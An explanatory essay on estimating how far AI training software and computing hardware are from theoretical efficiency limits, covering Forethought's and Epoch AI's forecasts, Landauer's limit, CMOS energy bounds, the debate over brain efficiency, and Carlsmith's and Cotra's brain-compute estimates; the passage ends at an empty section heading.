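# How far AI techniques are from theoretical efficiency limits: methods of estimation and their track record

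## What a claim about distance to a limit says

The computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls as researchers find better methods. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much further it can fall before no better method could help, and their estimates tend to be enormous. A typical example is *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It estimates that better software alone could multiply the useful computation behind AI by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about a trillion.

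A figure like this is the ratio between a present level and a limit, both expressed in the same unit. Each choice, of level, limit and unit, can shift the answer by several orders of magnitude.

Forethought's unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, and FLOP/J, operations per joule, measures energy efficiency. For the present level, Forethought's March 2025 note used a hypothetical GPT-6 with a training run of 1e29 FLOP. Forethought got that number by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as big as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which topped the capabilities index on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page in September 2026, but the 1e29 figure is a projection from before that model existed.

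Forethought calculated the distance to the limit in two steps. By the usual estimate, a human brain uses about 1e24 FLOP while growing up, five orders of magnitude less than 1e29 FLOP. Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways in which learning could be better than human learning, which gives a total of 9 to 15, and used the middle of that range.

The estimated distance depends on the starting point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published a few months later, started from 1e28 FLOP, which shrank the first piece from five orders of magnitude to four. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, also mentions a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, measured against the same 1e24 FLOP for a human upbringing. The match is a coincidence, because *GATE* starts from 1e36 FLOP, an estimate of what it would take to train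 an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do any job a person can.

### Counting computation

An AI system uses computation at two stages. In training, it adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it performs well on its data. Running the trained system, called inference, takes further computation with each use. *GATE* treats training as a fixed cost, because anyone who has the trained parameters can copy them for almost nothing, and inference as a recurring one.

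The two costs are partly interchangeable. A model that has more time to work on a problem at inference can match one with a larger training run, and *GATE* expresses this as

effective training scale = C × ι^(1/m)

where C is the training computation, ι is the factor by which inference computation goes up, and m is a constant that seems to lie between 1 and 2. With m = 2, a hundredfold increase at inference makes a model trained on 1e30 FLOP perform like one trained on 1e31. The exchange runs out after a few orders of magnitude. Still, a developer can make training look ten times cheaper by passing the bill to whoever runs the model, so it matters which bill a forecaster is counting. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lines up three published rates of improvement with halving times of between six and eight months. They look like independent confirmation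 of one another, yet one concerns training computation and another comes from the price of running models.

Dollars are an even worse unit for this purpose. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some of this reduction, by a factor of at least 200, came from cheaper chips. To separate the effects of algorithms and hardware, they write performance as a function of computation, and computation as a function of money. Better algorithms increase the performance achieved with a given amount of computation, while better hardware increases the computation a given amount of money buys.

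Suppose that reaching a capability takes 1e25 FLOP of training one year and 1e24 a few years later. Training efficiency, the inverse of the computation it takes to reach a given capability, has risen by one order of magnitude. Such a gain is usually called algorithmic progress, though the term also covers better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the name a bit of a misnomer because most of the gain may come from data. A developer who still uses 1e25 FLOP after the improvement has 1e26 FLOP of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year.

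Effective compute is appealing as a unit because of scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size, data and training computation. These formulas have worked well enough that forecasters often use effective compute as the sole measure of how capable a system is. This simplification is convenient, but it causes much of the trouble with estimates of distance.

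### Three meanings of "limit"

The strictest kind of limit is a proved lower bound, a mathematical proof that no method can do a task with fewer resources than a stated amount. For example, any method that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so no other method can reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by more than about 3%.

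But suppose the only proven lower bound came from the fact that every item must take part in at least one comparison. That bound, half a million comparisons, is valid but loose. Merge sort uses nearly forty times as many, and a better algorithm could close hardly any of that gap.

An existence proof is an actual system that already does the task with a certain amount of resources. It shows that this amount is enough, but leaves open whether another system could use less. The human brain is the standard example in this field, but a model that does with 1e24 FLOP what used to take 1e25 is also an existence proof.

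Some notation makes the relation plain. Let P be the present cost of a capability, M the true minimum (which nobody knows), L a proved lower bound and E the cost at which some existing system manages it. Then L ≤ M ≤ E, and so

P/E ≤ P/M ≤ P/L.

The quantity to estimate is P/M. An existence proof gives a minimum for this ratio, and a lower bound on M gives a maximum. If the brain learns with 1e24 FLOP what a model needs 1e29 FLOP to learn, the gap is at least five orders of magnitude. That conclusion assumes the two are equally capable. Forethought assumed that a FLOP in its GPT-6 would be as useful as a FLOP in a brain, but noted that it might be more or less useful.

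Epoch AI's *GATE* illustrates the other end of the inequality with ImageNet, a standard test in which a program sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Using a theorem about how many parameters a model needs to fit data smoothly, *GATE* estimates that training for this test might take as little as 1e11 FLOP. A leading image model had used 4e21, about ten orders of magnitude more. But the estimate assumes only about one photograph per category, and nobody has shown that a program could learn the task from so few. It also includes a guess about how far better methods could compress an image. Read generously, the estimate puts an upper limit of ten orders of magnitude on the possible improvement for this task, but it does not show that an improvement of that size is possible.

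Forecasters usually build their models around the third kind of limit, an effective limit, which is a person's estimate of the highest efficiency that any technology could reach in practice. It is hard to dispute that such a limit exists, since, as Forethought remarks, a basic calculator will never match a top human expert, but its location is much less certain. *GATE* sets the default at 100,000 times the software efficiency of 2025, allows anything from 50 to 100 million, and calls the parameter "highly speculative". Its supporting arguments are the ten orders of magnitude from ImageNet, the twelve from the brain, and a hunch that the past decade's gain of about four orders could be repeated. None of these gives the default of five orders, which is a judgement made after looking at all of them. That is probably the best anyone can do, but the figure doesn't have the authority of the theorem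 or of the brain.

### Gains downwards and gains upwards

Better software can let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, or greater capability with the same computation. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect, because it lets more people build a given system, and the second the performance effect, because it lets the biggest spenders build a better one. The access effect is also called catch-up progress, as in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which contrasts it with progress at the frontier.

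In the simplest case, an innovation shifts the whole curve of capability against the logarithm of training computation to the left by a factor of k. A capability that used to require computation b now requires b/k, and training with computation b now reaches the capability that used to require k × b. The saving at fixed capability and the gain at fixed computation are therefore the same factor, so measuring either one gives the other.

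The picture fails when the curve changes slope as well as position. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the efficiency gains in their experiments grew with the amount of computation. In a comparison that Epoch AI highlights, the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM network at 1e15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3e16 FLOP. Because such gains depend on scale, a figure from large training runs overstates how much the same innovation helps in small ones.

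Some techniques reduce the computation needed for a given capability without raising the highest capability available. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. But Epoch AI points out that distillation doesn't open up capabilities beyond the largest model's, since the small model learns from a large one that somebody has already trained. Performance on a task can also reach its maximum. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so any further gain on that task can only come from using less computation.

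The compute needed for learning can only fall so far. Twelve orders of magnitude below 1e29 FLOP is 1e17 FLOP, which is under two minutes of one person's thinking if, as Forethought assumes, a brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s. It is very hard to believe that anything could learn all that an advanced AI knows with so little compute. Forethought accordingly says in a footnote that its 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning are gains upwards, and that the room downwards could be much smaller.

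The headline figure therefore combines gains in two directions. The first five orders of magnitude run downwards, because they compare two learners of supposedly equal ability, one of which uses far less computation. The rest run upwards. Adding the two parts is valid only if a gain has the same size in both directions, as it does in the simple picture. The upward part is also measured in a hypothetical unit. Saying that a 1e29 FLOP run could become 12 orders of magnitude better means that it would match a 1e41 FLOP run with the old software, and nobody will ever carry out that run to check.

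### Who relies on the figures

Models of how fast AI could improve itself need an estimate of how much further software efficiency can rise before it reaches the limit. Forethought simulated what happens once AI systems take over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the simulation, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress speeds up only while r is above 1. Forethought's median starting value for r was 1.2. r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the effective limit, so at the median it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance, counted in doublings. If the limit is nearer, progress slows sooner. Forethought considered it unlikely, at about 20%, that more than ten years of AI progress would happen in one year, and it listed a limit more than ten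 orders of magnitude away as one of the conditions for that outcome.

Economists of automation use a limit in much the same way. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by the fraction of the distance to the limit that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale. With the default limit of five orders of magnitude, growth falls to half its unhindered rate once software efficiency has improved by two and a half orders, or about 300-fold. A guess about a remote limit therefore affects the forecast from the first simulated year. *GATE* also applies one efficiency factor to all computation, whatever the size of the run, and lists this among its limitations.

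Regulators need to know how much less computation could produce the same capability. Some proposed rules identify dangerous AI systems by the computation used to train them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime in which states forbid training runs above a threshold and monitor all large clusters of AI chips. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold, the threshold has to fall tenfold too, and the rules have to cover smaller clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the required computation falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and expects the approach to become unworkable at some point if the fall continues, for instance once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train such a system. Whether that point can ever arrive depends on how far the required computation can fall, which can't be determined from an estimate of how much better the largest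 models could become.

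## Physical limits on computing hardware

Better chips also increase effective compute, but physics limits how efficient they can become. Forethought's 2025 note estimates that chip technology could contribute about 6 orders of magnitude, on top of the 12 from software. The chip gains are measured here in FLOP/J because energy supply limits total computation in the long run.

### Landauer's limit

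The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 either way, so the memory has half as many possible states as before. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states shrink, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory lost, and they gain it as heat. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, puts the minimum at room temperature at 2.85e-21 joules. Physicists first measured so small a release of heat in 2012, by tracking a tiny bead as it flipped between two wells of laser light, as Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, reported.

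One joule therefore pays for at most about 3e20 erasures. To turn this into FLOP/J, Forethought counted the bits that disappear in an 8-bit operation. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so eight bits are gone, and Forethought rounded up to ten to allow for intermediate steps:

3e20 erasures/J ÷ 10 erasures/FLOP = 3e19 FLOP/J.

Forethought put the chips of 2025 at about 1e13 FLOP/J. The ratio is 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

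By the same count, a 4-bit operation needs about 5 erasures and a 16-bit operation about 20, so the ceiling becomes 6e19 FLOP/J at 4 bits and 1.5e19 FLOP/J at 16 bits. These shifts are small if the figure for present chips is for the same precision as the ceiling.

The assumed number of erasures matters much more. Ten is about right if the circuit loses only information that can't be recovered from the result. But an ordinary circuit loses information at every gate. An AND gate turns two bits into one, and a textbook 8-bit multiplier has 64 of them before it adds anything. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that even a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation would take four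 times as many, or 120 to 12,000. If every switch dissipated exactly kT ln 2, the ceiling would drop to between 2.5e16 and 2.5e18 FLOP/J, and the gap to between 3.4 and 5.4 orders of magnitude. Forethought calls its 3e19 FLOP/J a ballpark limit for non-reversible computing, but a chip could reach it only if the arithmetic inside each operation were nearly reversible.

Reversible computing isn't subject to Landauer's limit because it erases nothing. For example, a gate can receive bits a and b and output a together with "a XOR b", which is 1 when the two differ. Anyone who has the outputs can work out the inputs, so no two states have merged into one and the second law doesn't require the gate to release heat. But leftover information accumulates, and erasing it would release heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can copy out its answer and then run backwards, which returns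 the leftovers to their starting state. This takes extra time and memory, and *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* lists several decades of papers on that trade-off. Markov describes superconducting circuits, cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero, that used less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they apparently didn't scale to large sizes. So 3e19 FLOP/J isn't a limit on all possible computers, but exceeding it would require a kind of machine that nobody has built at a useful size.

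### What conventional chips could reach

Ho and colleagues asked a narrower question: how far can the present technology go? Nearly all processors use CMOS, a design in which transistors represent bits by electric charge and lose most of the stored energy as heat whenever they switch. Such a chip spends energy on switching transistors, charging the wires between them, brief short circuits during switching, leakage through idle transistors, and storage. Ho and colleagues dropped storage because it is tiny and short circuits because they change the answer by a factor of 1.5 at most. They dropped leakage too, since newer fin-shaped transistors have reduced it by orders of magnitude. That leaves transistors and wires:

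energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Q | energy per transistor switch | 3e-20 to 1e-18 J |
| N | transistor switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C | capacitance of a metre of wire | 2e-11 to 2e-10 F |
| L | average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| W | wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| V | supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

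The low end of Q is about ten times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor with a smaller energy barrier would lose its bit to random thermal motion. The low end of N is based on a circuit diagram of a 4-bit multiplier, which needs roughly 300 transistors. About a tenth of them switch at any one time. The capacitance of wires hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, so the tenfold improvement at the low end of the capacitance range is generous. A voltage of 0.036 volts is theoretically possible, but Ho and colleagues think that the error correction needed at that voltage would cancel out the savings.

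They then drew values at random from these ranges, treating every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely, and calculated the energy for each draw. The resulting efficiencies had a geometric mean of 4.7e15 FLOP/J at 4-bit precision and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. They compared this with NVIDIA's H100, then a leading AI chip, which performs about 1.4e12 operations per joule at 16 bits. Under the square rule, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the estimated limit at 16 bits is 2.9e14 FLOP/J, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. Efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

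This ceiling is about four orders of magnitude below the one from Landauer's limit. In the middle of the ranges, a switch uses about 60 times kT ln 2. An operation also takes about 300 switches, whereas Forethought's method would count five erasures, a further factor of 60. Together, these two factors explain a 3,600-fold difference, and the wires account for much of the rest.

The ranges are judgements, and the estimate depends on them. They are optimistic in one respect, because the wire lengths come from the arithmetic unit alone. Fetching a single bit from external memory takes about 5e-12 joules today, over thirty times as much as a 16-bit operation. But the estimate also leaves out optical links, analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, any of which might be more efficient than it allows.

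### The chips of 2026

NVIDIA's Rubin chip, described in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), can be checked against the 2023 ceiling. NVIDIA gives peak training rates of 35e15 operations per second at 4 bits, 17.5e15 at 8 bits and 4e15 at 16 bits. It doesn't state the chip's power on the same page, but it puts 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt site, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the site's other equipment. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a less reliable source, puts the chip alone at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. The last column below compares the chip alone with the 2023 ceiling, after conversion by the square rule.

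| Precision | FLOP/J, whole site | FLOP/J, chip alone | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4e13 | 1.5e13 to 1.9e13 | 240- to 310-fold |
| 8-bit | 7e12 | 7.6e12 to 9.7e12 | 120- to 155-fold |
| 16-bit | 1.6e12 | 1.7e12 to 2.2e12 | 130- to 170-fold |

Forethought's figure of 1e13 was about right for 8-bit operations. At 16 bits, efficiency has improved only 1.2- to 1.6-fold since the H100 came out in 2022, whereas the older trend would have given a nearly threefold improvement. Comparing the H100's 16-bit figure with Rubin's 4-bit figure gives a gain of more than tenfold, but most of that comes from counting smaller operations. NVIDIA may well have given up some 16-bit performance to make room for the lower precisions that AI developers now want.

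The 4-bit row shows more room for improvement than the original 207-fold, which suggests a weakness in the square rule. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes Rubin 4.4 times faster, about what the rule predicts, but going from 8 to 4 only doubles its speed. One likely reason is that the energy needed to move a number grows in proportion to its bits, so data movement takes a larger share of the total as arithmetic uses less. Whatever the reason, 2026 chips have made little of the improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated was possible, and they are too far from the estimated limit to test it.

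### Is the brain close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the human brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit on energy efficiency. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had put the distance at about six orders of magnitude, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, supports Yudkowsky's position. Cannell estimates that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI matches people. There would be little left to gain if the brain is already near the limit.

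Cannell argues that kT ln 2 is too low for practical use, since it holds only for a bit that takes forever to switch or comes out wrong half the time. He puts a reliable bit at about 1.6e-19 joules, 56 times the minimum and well inside the range that Ho and colleagues used. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and assumes that a bit uses that much energy to cross each tile. Sending a bit along a millimetre of wire then takes about 100 femtojoules (1e-13 joules), or 10 femtojoules at low voltage with heavy error correction. Wires on real chips use about this much.

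The brain has roughly a billion metres of wiring, which carries around 10 bits a second, so the rule gives about 1 watt. Cannell adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which needs about 100,000 charge carriers to reach 8-bit precision despite noise. Since the brain runs on about 10 watts, it has little room for improvement. By similar reasoning, he estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were one to two orders of magnitude from their limits, and he expected their energy efficiency to improve by less than one further order of magnitude. That is far less than the 207-fold improvement forecast by Ho and colleagues, but the small gain since the H100 fits either forecast.

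Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk in support of Cannell's view, organised a prize contest for technical criticism of it and announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. The objections centred on the tiles. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, who wrote *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, considered a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, with the voltage at one end rising over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together. No tile ever holds a different bit from its neighbour, so no bits are copied or erased along the way and Landauer's limit does not apply.

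Another winner, who writes as spxtr, found a counterexample in a product catalogue. A 100-metre coaxial cable listed there turns about 0.9 of every watt sent through it at 5 gigahertz into heat. With ordinary thermal noise, information theory allows the cable to carry 160 billion bits a second, so it loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. Cannell answered that the tile should be longer in thicker wires, equal to the distance an electron travels between collisions, and that his model then roughly fits the cable. But if the tile's length depends on the type of wire, the bound is hard to accept as a law of physics.

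The standard formula for wires, C × V², explains why Cannell's number fits present chips. With today's capacitance and 0.7 volts, it gives about 100 femtojoules per millimetre. At 0.1 volts it gives 2, which is below the floor of 10. As spxtr noted, chips use as much energy as they do for engineering reasons. Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, came to think that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

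The brain could still be close to the best that its own materials allow. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons, the fibres that carry nerve signals, may already be about as small as they can get. That is a much weaker claim than Cannell's, and even his wouldn't settle how efficiently the brain thinks. A commenter on the award post noted that FLOP/s measures what a machine delivers to its user, while a "synaptic operation" is an event inside the brain. Even if each synaptic operation used as little energy as physics allows, a better method might need far fewer of them.

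### How earlier limits fared

Chip engineers have run into supposed limits for decades, and Markov examined what happened to several of them. One was that a lens can't focus light to a spot much smaller than the light's wavelength divided by 2.8. That should have kept chipmakers from printing 65-nanometre features with their 193-nanometre lasers. They still used the same lasers for the generations that the industry labels 45, 22 and 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out right. When the insulating layer in transistors got down to a few atoms thick, they switched to fin-shaped transistors, which allow a thicker layer.

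The fins also made a forecast wrong. In the early 2000s the industry's official roadmap predicted that leakage would become the main use of power in processors by the end of the decade, but Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement that put it below 2%. They also cite Michael Frank's 2005 estimate that the technology of the day could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. Rubin can do at least 14 billion, although its designers focused mainly on low precision. It's hard to say whether Frank was wrong, because his estimate was for 2005 technology and he gave no margin of error.

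Some predictions were too optimistic. Forecasters expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached only 3 to 4. Heat was the obstacle. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz project in 2004, and the H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz. The limit on clock speed has held for over twenty years, but designers worked around it by putting many slower processors on one chip. By 2014, executives at Microsoft and IBM had declared the era of these multicore chips over as well, yet NVIDIA's current central processor has 88 cores.

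Markov reviewed limits on computation and found that those from basic physics were mostly too loose to matter, while the tight ones usually depended on a design choice that engineers later changed. He found one exception, in parallel computing. Signals take time to cross space, so a calculation of T steps needs at least roughly the cube root of T steps on a flat chip, or the fourth root in a solid block, however many processors share the work. For a trillion steps, these minimums are about 10,000 and 1,000 steps.

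Predictions of the end of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, usually every two years, show the same contrast. Two estimates from basic physics gave it another 150 and 600 years. The industry's consensus in 2014 was 10 to 20 years, or some time between 2024 and 2034. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one large die, while Rubin has 336 billion spread over two large dies and two smaller ones. Density has therefore at most about doubled in four years, whereas Moore's law would require it to quadruple. This slowdown has come roughly when the industry expected Moore's law to end.

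## The human brain as a benchmark for computation

Forecasters who think AI software can still improve by many orders of magnitude often start from the 1e24 FLOP that a human brain supposedly uses while growing up. Nobody has measured this figure; it is calculated by multiplying the brain's speed by the number of seconds it takes to grow up. The speed is hard to estimate because brains don't compute in floating-point operations. Carlsmith (2020) estimated this speed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

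Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can, given the right software and enough memory.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's speed

Carlsmith's own summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, describes four methods.

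| Method | What it counts | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals between brain cells | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Functional, from the retina | edge and motion detection | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Functional, from the retina | networks that imitate retinal cells | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | programs that classify images | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Limit | bits the brain has the energy to erase | at most 1e19 to 7e21 |
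| Communication | information moved around the brain | 1e14 or less, or 1e16 to 3e17 |

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. A neuron sends electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through synapses. Whatever else goes on inside the cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends, so a model that reproduces the signals can leave the rest out. This saves a great deal, since by one estimate a real-time simulation of the brain's molecules would take 4e29 FLOP/s. The calculation has two steps:

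1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e15 events per second

1e13 to 1e15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per event = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per event is enough for a simple model of how a spike affects the next neuron, and the extra factor of 100 allows for complications. A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s for each of the brain's roughly 1e11 neurons, which again gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed set of equations for a neuron's voltage, though he expected many computational neuroscientists to consider it unnecessary. He thought that learning would probably fit within the range too, and that other kinds of signal would add little because they are slower, rarer, less precise or less clearly relevant to the brain's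 function.

The result depends heavily on the firing rate, which many earlier estimates put between 10 and 200 spikes a second. At 100 a second, the same calculation gives 1e16 to 1e19 FLOP/s. Some artificial networks that imitate single neurons use so much computation that a whole brain of them might need 1e21 FLOP/s. But counting parts can give too high a figure. An efficient chip might switch about 300 transistors for each 4-bit operation, so counting one operation per switch would overestimate its speed about 300-fold. The brain may have similar overheads, since its neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work.

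The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, rather than counting the brain's parts. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the light-sensitive tissue in the eye, does the equivalent of 1e9 calculations a second when it detects edges and motion. The scaling factor from retina to brain is between 1,000 and 1 million, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. But the retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates movement. Networks that predict its output more fully use at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec estimated, though that may be far more than the job requires.

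Carlsmith based his estimate for the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, on EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies photographs. It uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise around ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 1e10 FLOP/s. He then guessed what share of the visual cortex does this job, and how much more computation the program would need to do it as well as a person. His middle guesses were 1% and a factor of 100, which he called "very made-up". Since the visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, these guesses imply 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

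A functional estimate is an awkward benchmark for AI because it measures the brain's work by the efficiency of today's programs. If somebody writes an image classifier that needs a tenth of the computation, the estimate for the brain falls tenfold. If the same discovery also cuts the computation needed to train AI tenfold, the measured gap between AI and the brain does not change.

The limit method applies Landauer's principle to the brain's energy supply. A computer running on about 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most 7e21 bits a second. That allows about 1e21 FLOP/s if an 8-bit operation erases only the bits it must, and about 1e19 with the multiplier circuits of present chips. These aren't strict upper bounds on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because a computer might need many operations to imitate something the brain does with hardly any erasures. Carlsmith still doubted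 that the true requirement was higher, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it wasn't.

Carlsmith discussed the communication method only briefly. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a graphics chip that performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers on a standard network-search test, counting each spike through a synapse as one step of the search. The supercomputers could perform 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and applying the same ratio to the brain gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. The two results differ by at least a factor of 100, and Carlsmith had not checked either.

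### What the figure of 1e15 means

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 1e21. He cautioned that none of his methods directly estimates the minimum computation needed. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only known bridge is made of steel. Someone might work out that 100,000 bricks could replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Evolution also had to produce a brain that the body could grow and feed, and it could never start from scratch. For these and other reasons, Carlsmith found the arguments for a figure below his range more convincing than the arguments for one above it.

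Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, no software could match the whole brain with much less computation, however wasteful the brain is at other tasks. Carlsmith didn't investigate this, and it's hard to see how anyone could test it without better methods to compare with the brain's.

The human brain shows that 20 watts and a few decades can produce an adult mind, but not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, because nobody has run a working model of a human brain on a computer of any speed. The 1e15 figure depends on judgements about which details of the brain matter, and Carlsmith suspected that the experts he spoke to were more sympathetic than average to low figures.

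### From speed to a lifetime of learning

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used Carlsmith's work to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. One of her calculations treats a person's upbringing as a training run. She took about 1 billion seconds, or 32 years, as the time from birth to peak productivity:

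1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 s = 1e24 FLOP

The estimate depends far more on the brain's assumed speed than on the choice of age. Stopping at 18 would reduce it by less than half, whereas Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives lifetime totals from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

Carlsmith counted learning new tasks among the things a brain does, so his estimate of the brain's speed has to cover learning. This supports using it to estimate the computation needed for training, even though people learn as they live and developers usually train a model before running it.

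The gap between AI and people then depends on which training run one compares with a human lifetime. Each gap below is in orders of magnitude, calculated as the base-10 logarithm of the training run's computation minus that of the lifetime figure.

| Training run | Gap if a lifetime is 1e22 FLOP | Gap if it is 1e24 | Gap if it is 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e29 FLOP (assumed future run) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
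| 1e28 FLOP (assumed future run) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The figure for xAI's Grok 4 model was the largest that Epoch AI had published as of September 2025. With that figure, the central estimate of the gap is about 500-fold, and Carlsmith's range allows for a gap between 5-fold and 50,000-fold. Using this completed run instead of one that forecasters expected reduces the central gap from five orders of magnitude to less than three.

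### The claim that AI learns 100,000 times less efficiently

The often-repeated factor of 100,000 is the central figure in the top row, Forethought's comparison of GPT-6 with a human lifetime. It relies on a training run that had not taken place and on an estimate of brain speed that could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. It also counts only one lifetime, with nothing before it, and assumes that each operation is equally useful in the model and in the brain. It does not measure how existing language models learn.

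The comparison is fair only if the two learners end up equally capable. If a model trained with 1e29 FLOP is less capable than a person, current methods would need more compute to match a person, so the real gap is wider than estimated, and it is narrower if the model is more capable.

For language models it isn't clear which case applies, because their strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's. One model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and Portuguese grammar, a combination no human upbringing produces, but may fail at something most people find easy. Anyone who wants a single number for the gap has to decide how much each ability counts.

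The comparison also counts only one human brain. That is reasonable if the model has to match an ordinary adult. If it has to match the best person in each field, one lifetime is too little to count, because many people train for each one who reaches the top, and nobody knows in advance who that will be.

A larger training run also makes the same algorithms look less efficient. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to Cotra's report, puts the training of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, at about 2.5e24 FLOP. By the method used in the table, PaLM was 2.5 times less efficient than a person, and Grok 4 was 500 times less efficient because its training run was 200 times larger. Developers had spent more on training to get better models, so the difference doesn't mean that AI methods got 200 times worse in three years.

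The measured gap depends largely on how much computation developers use, and it reflects the quality of their software only if the model's ability stays fixed. If a developer repeated PaLM's training with the same methods and a thousand times the computation, the gap would grow by three orders of magnitude. If the developer instead used a method ten times more efficient to build a better model with the same amount of computation as PaLM, the gap would not shrink.

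### Does evolution count as training?

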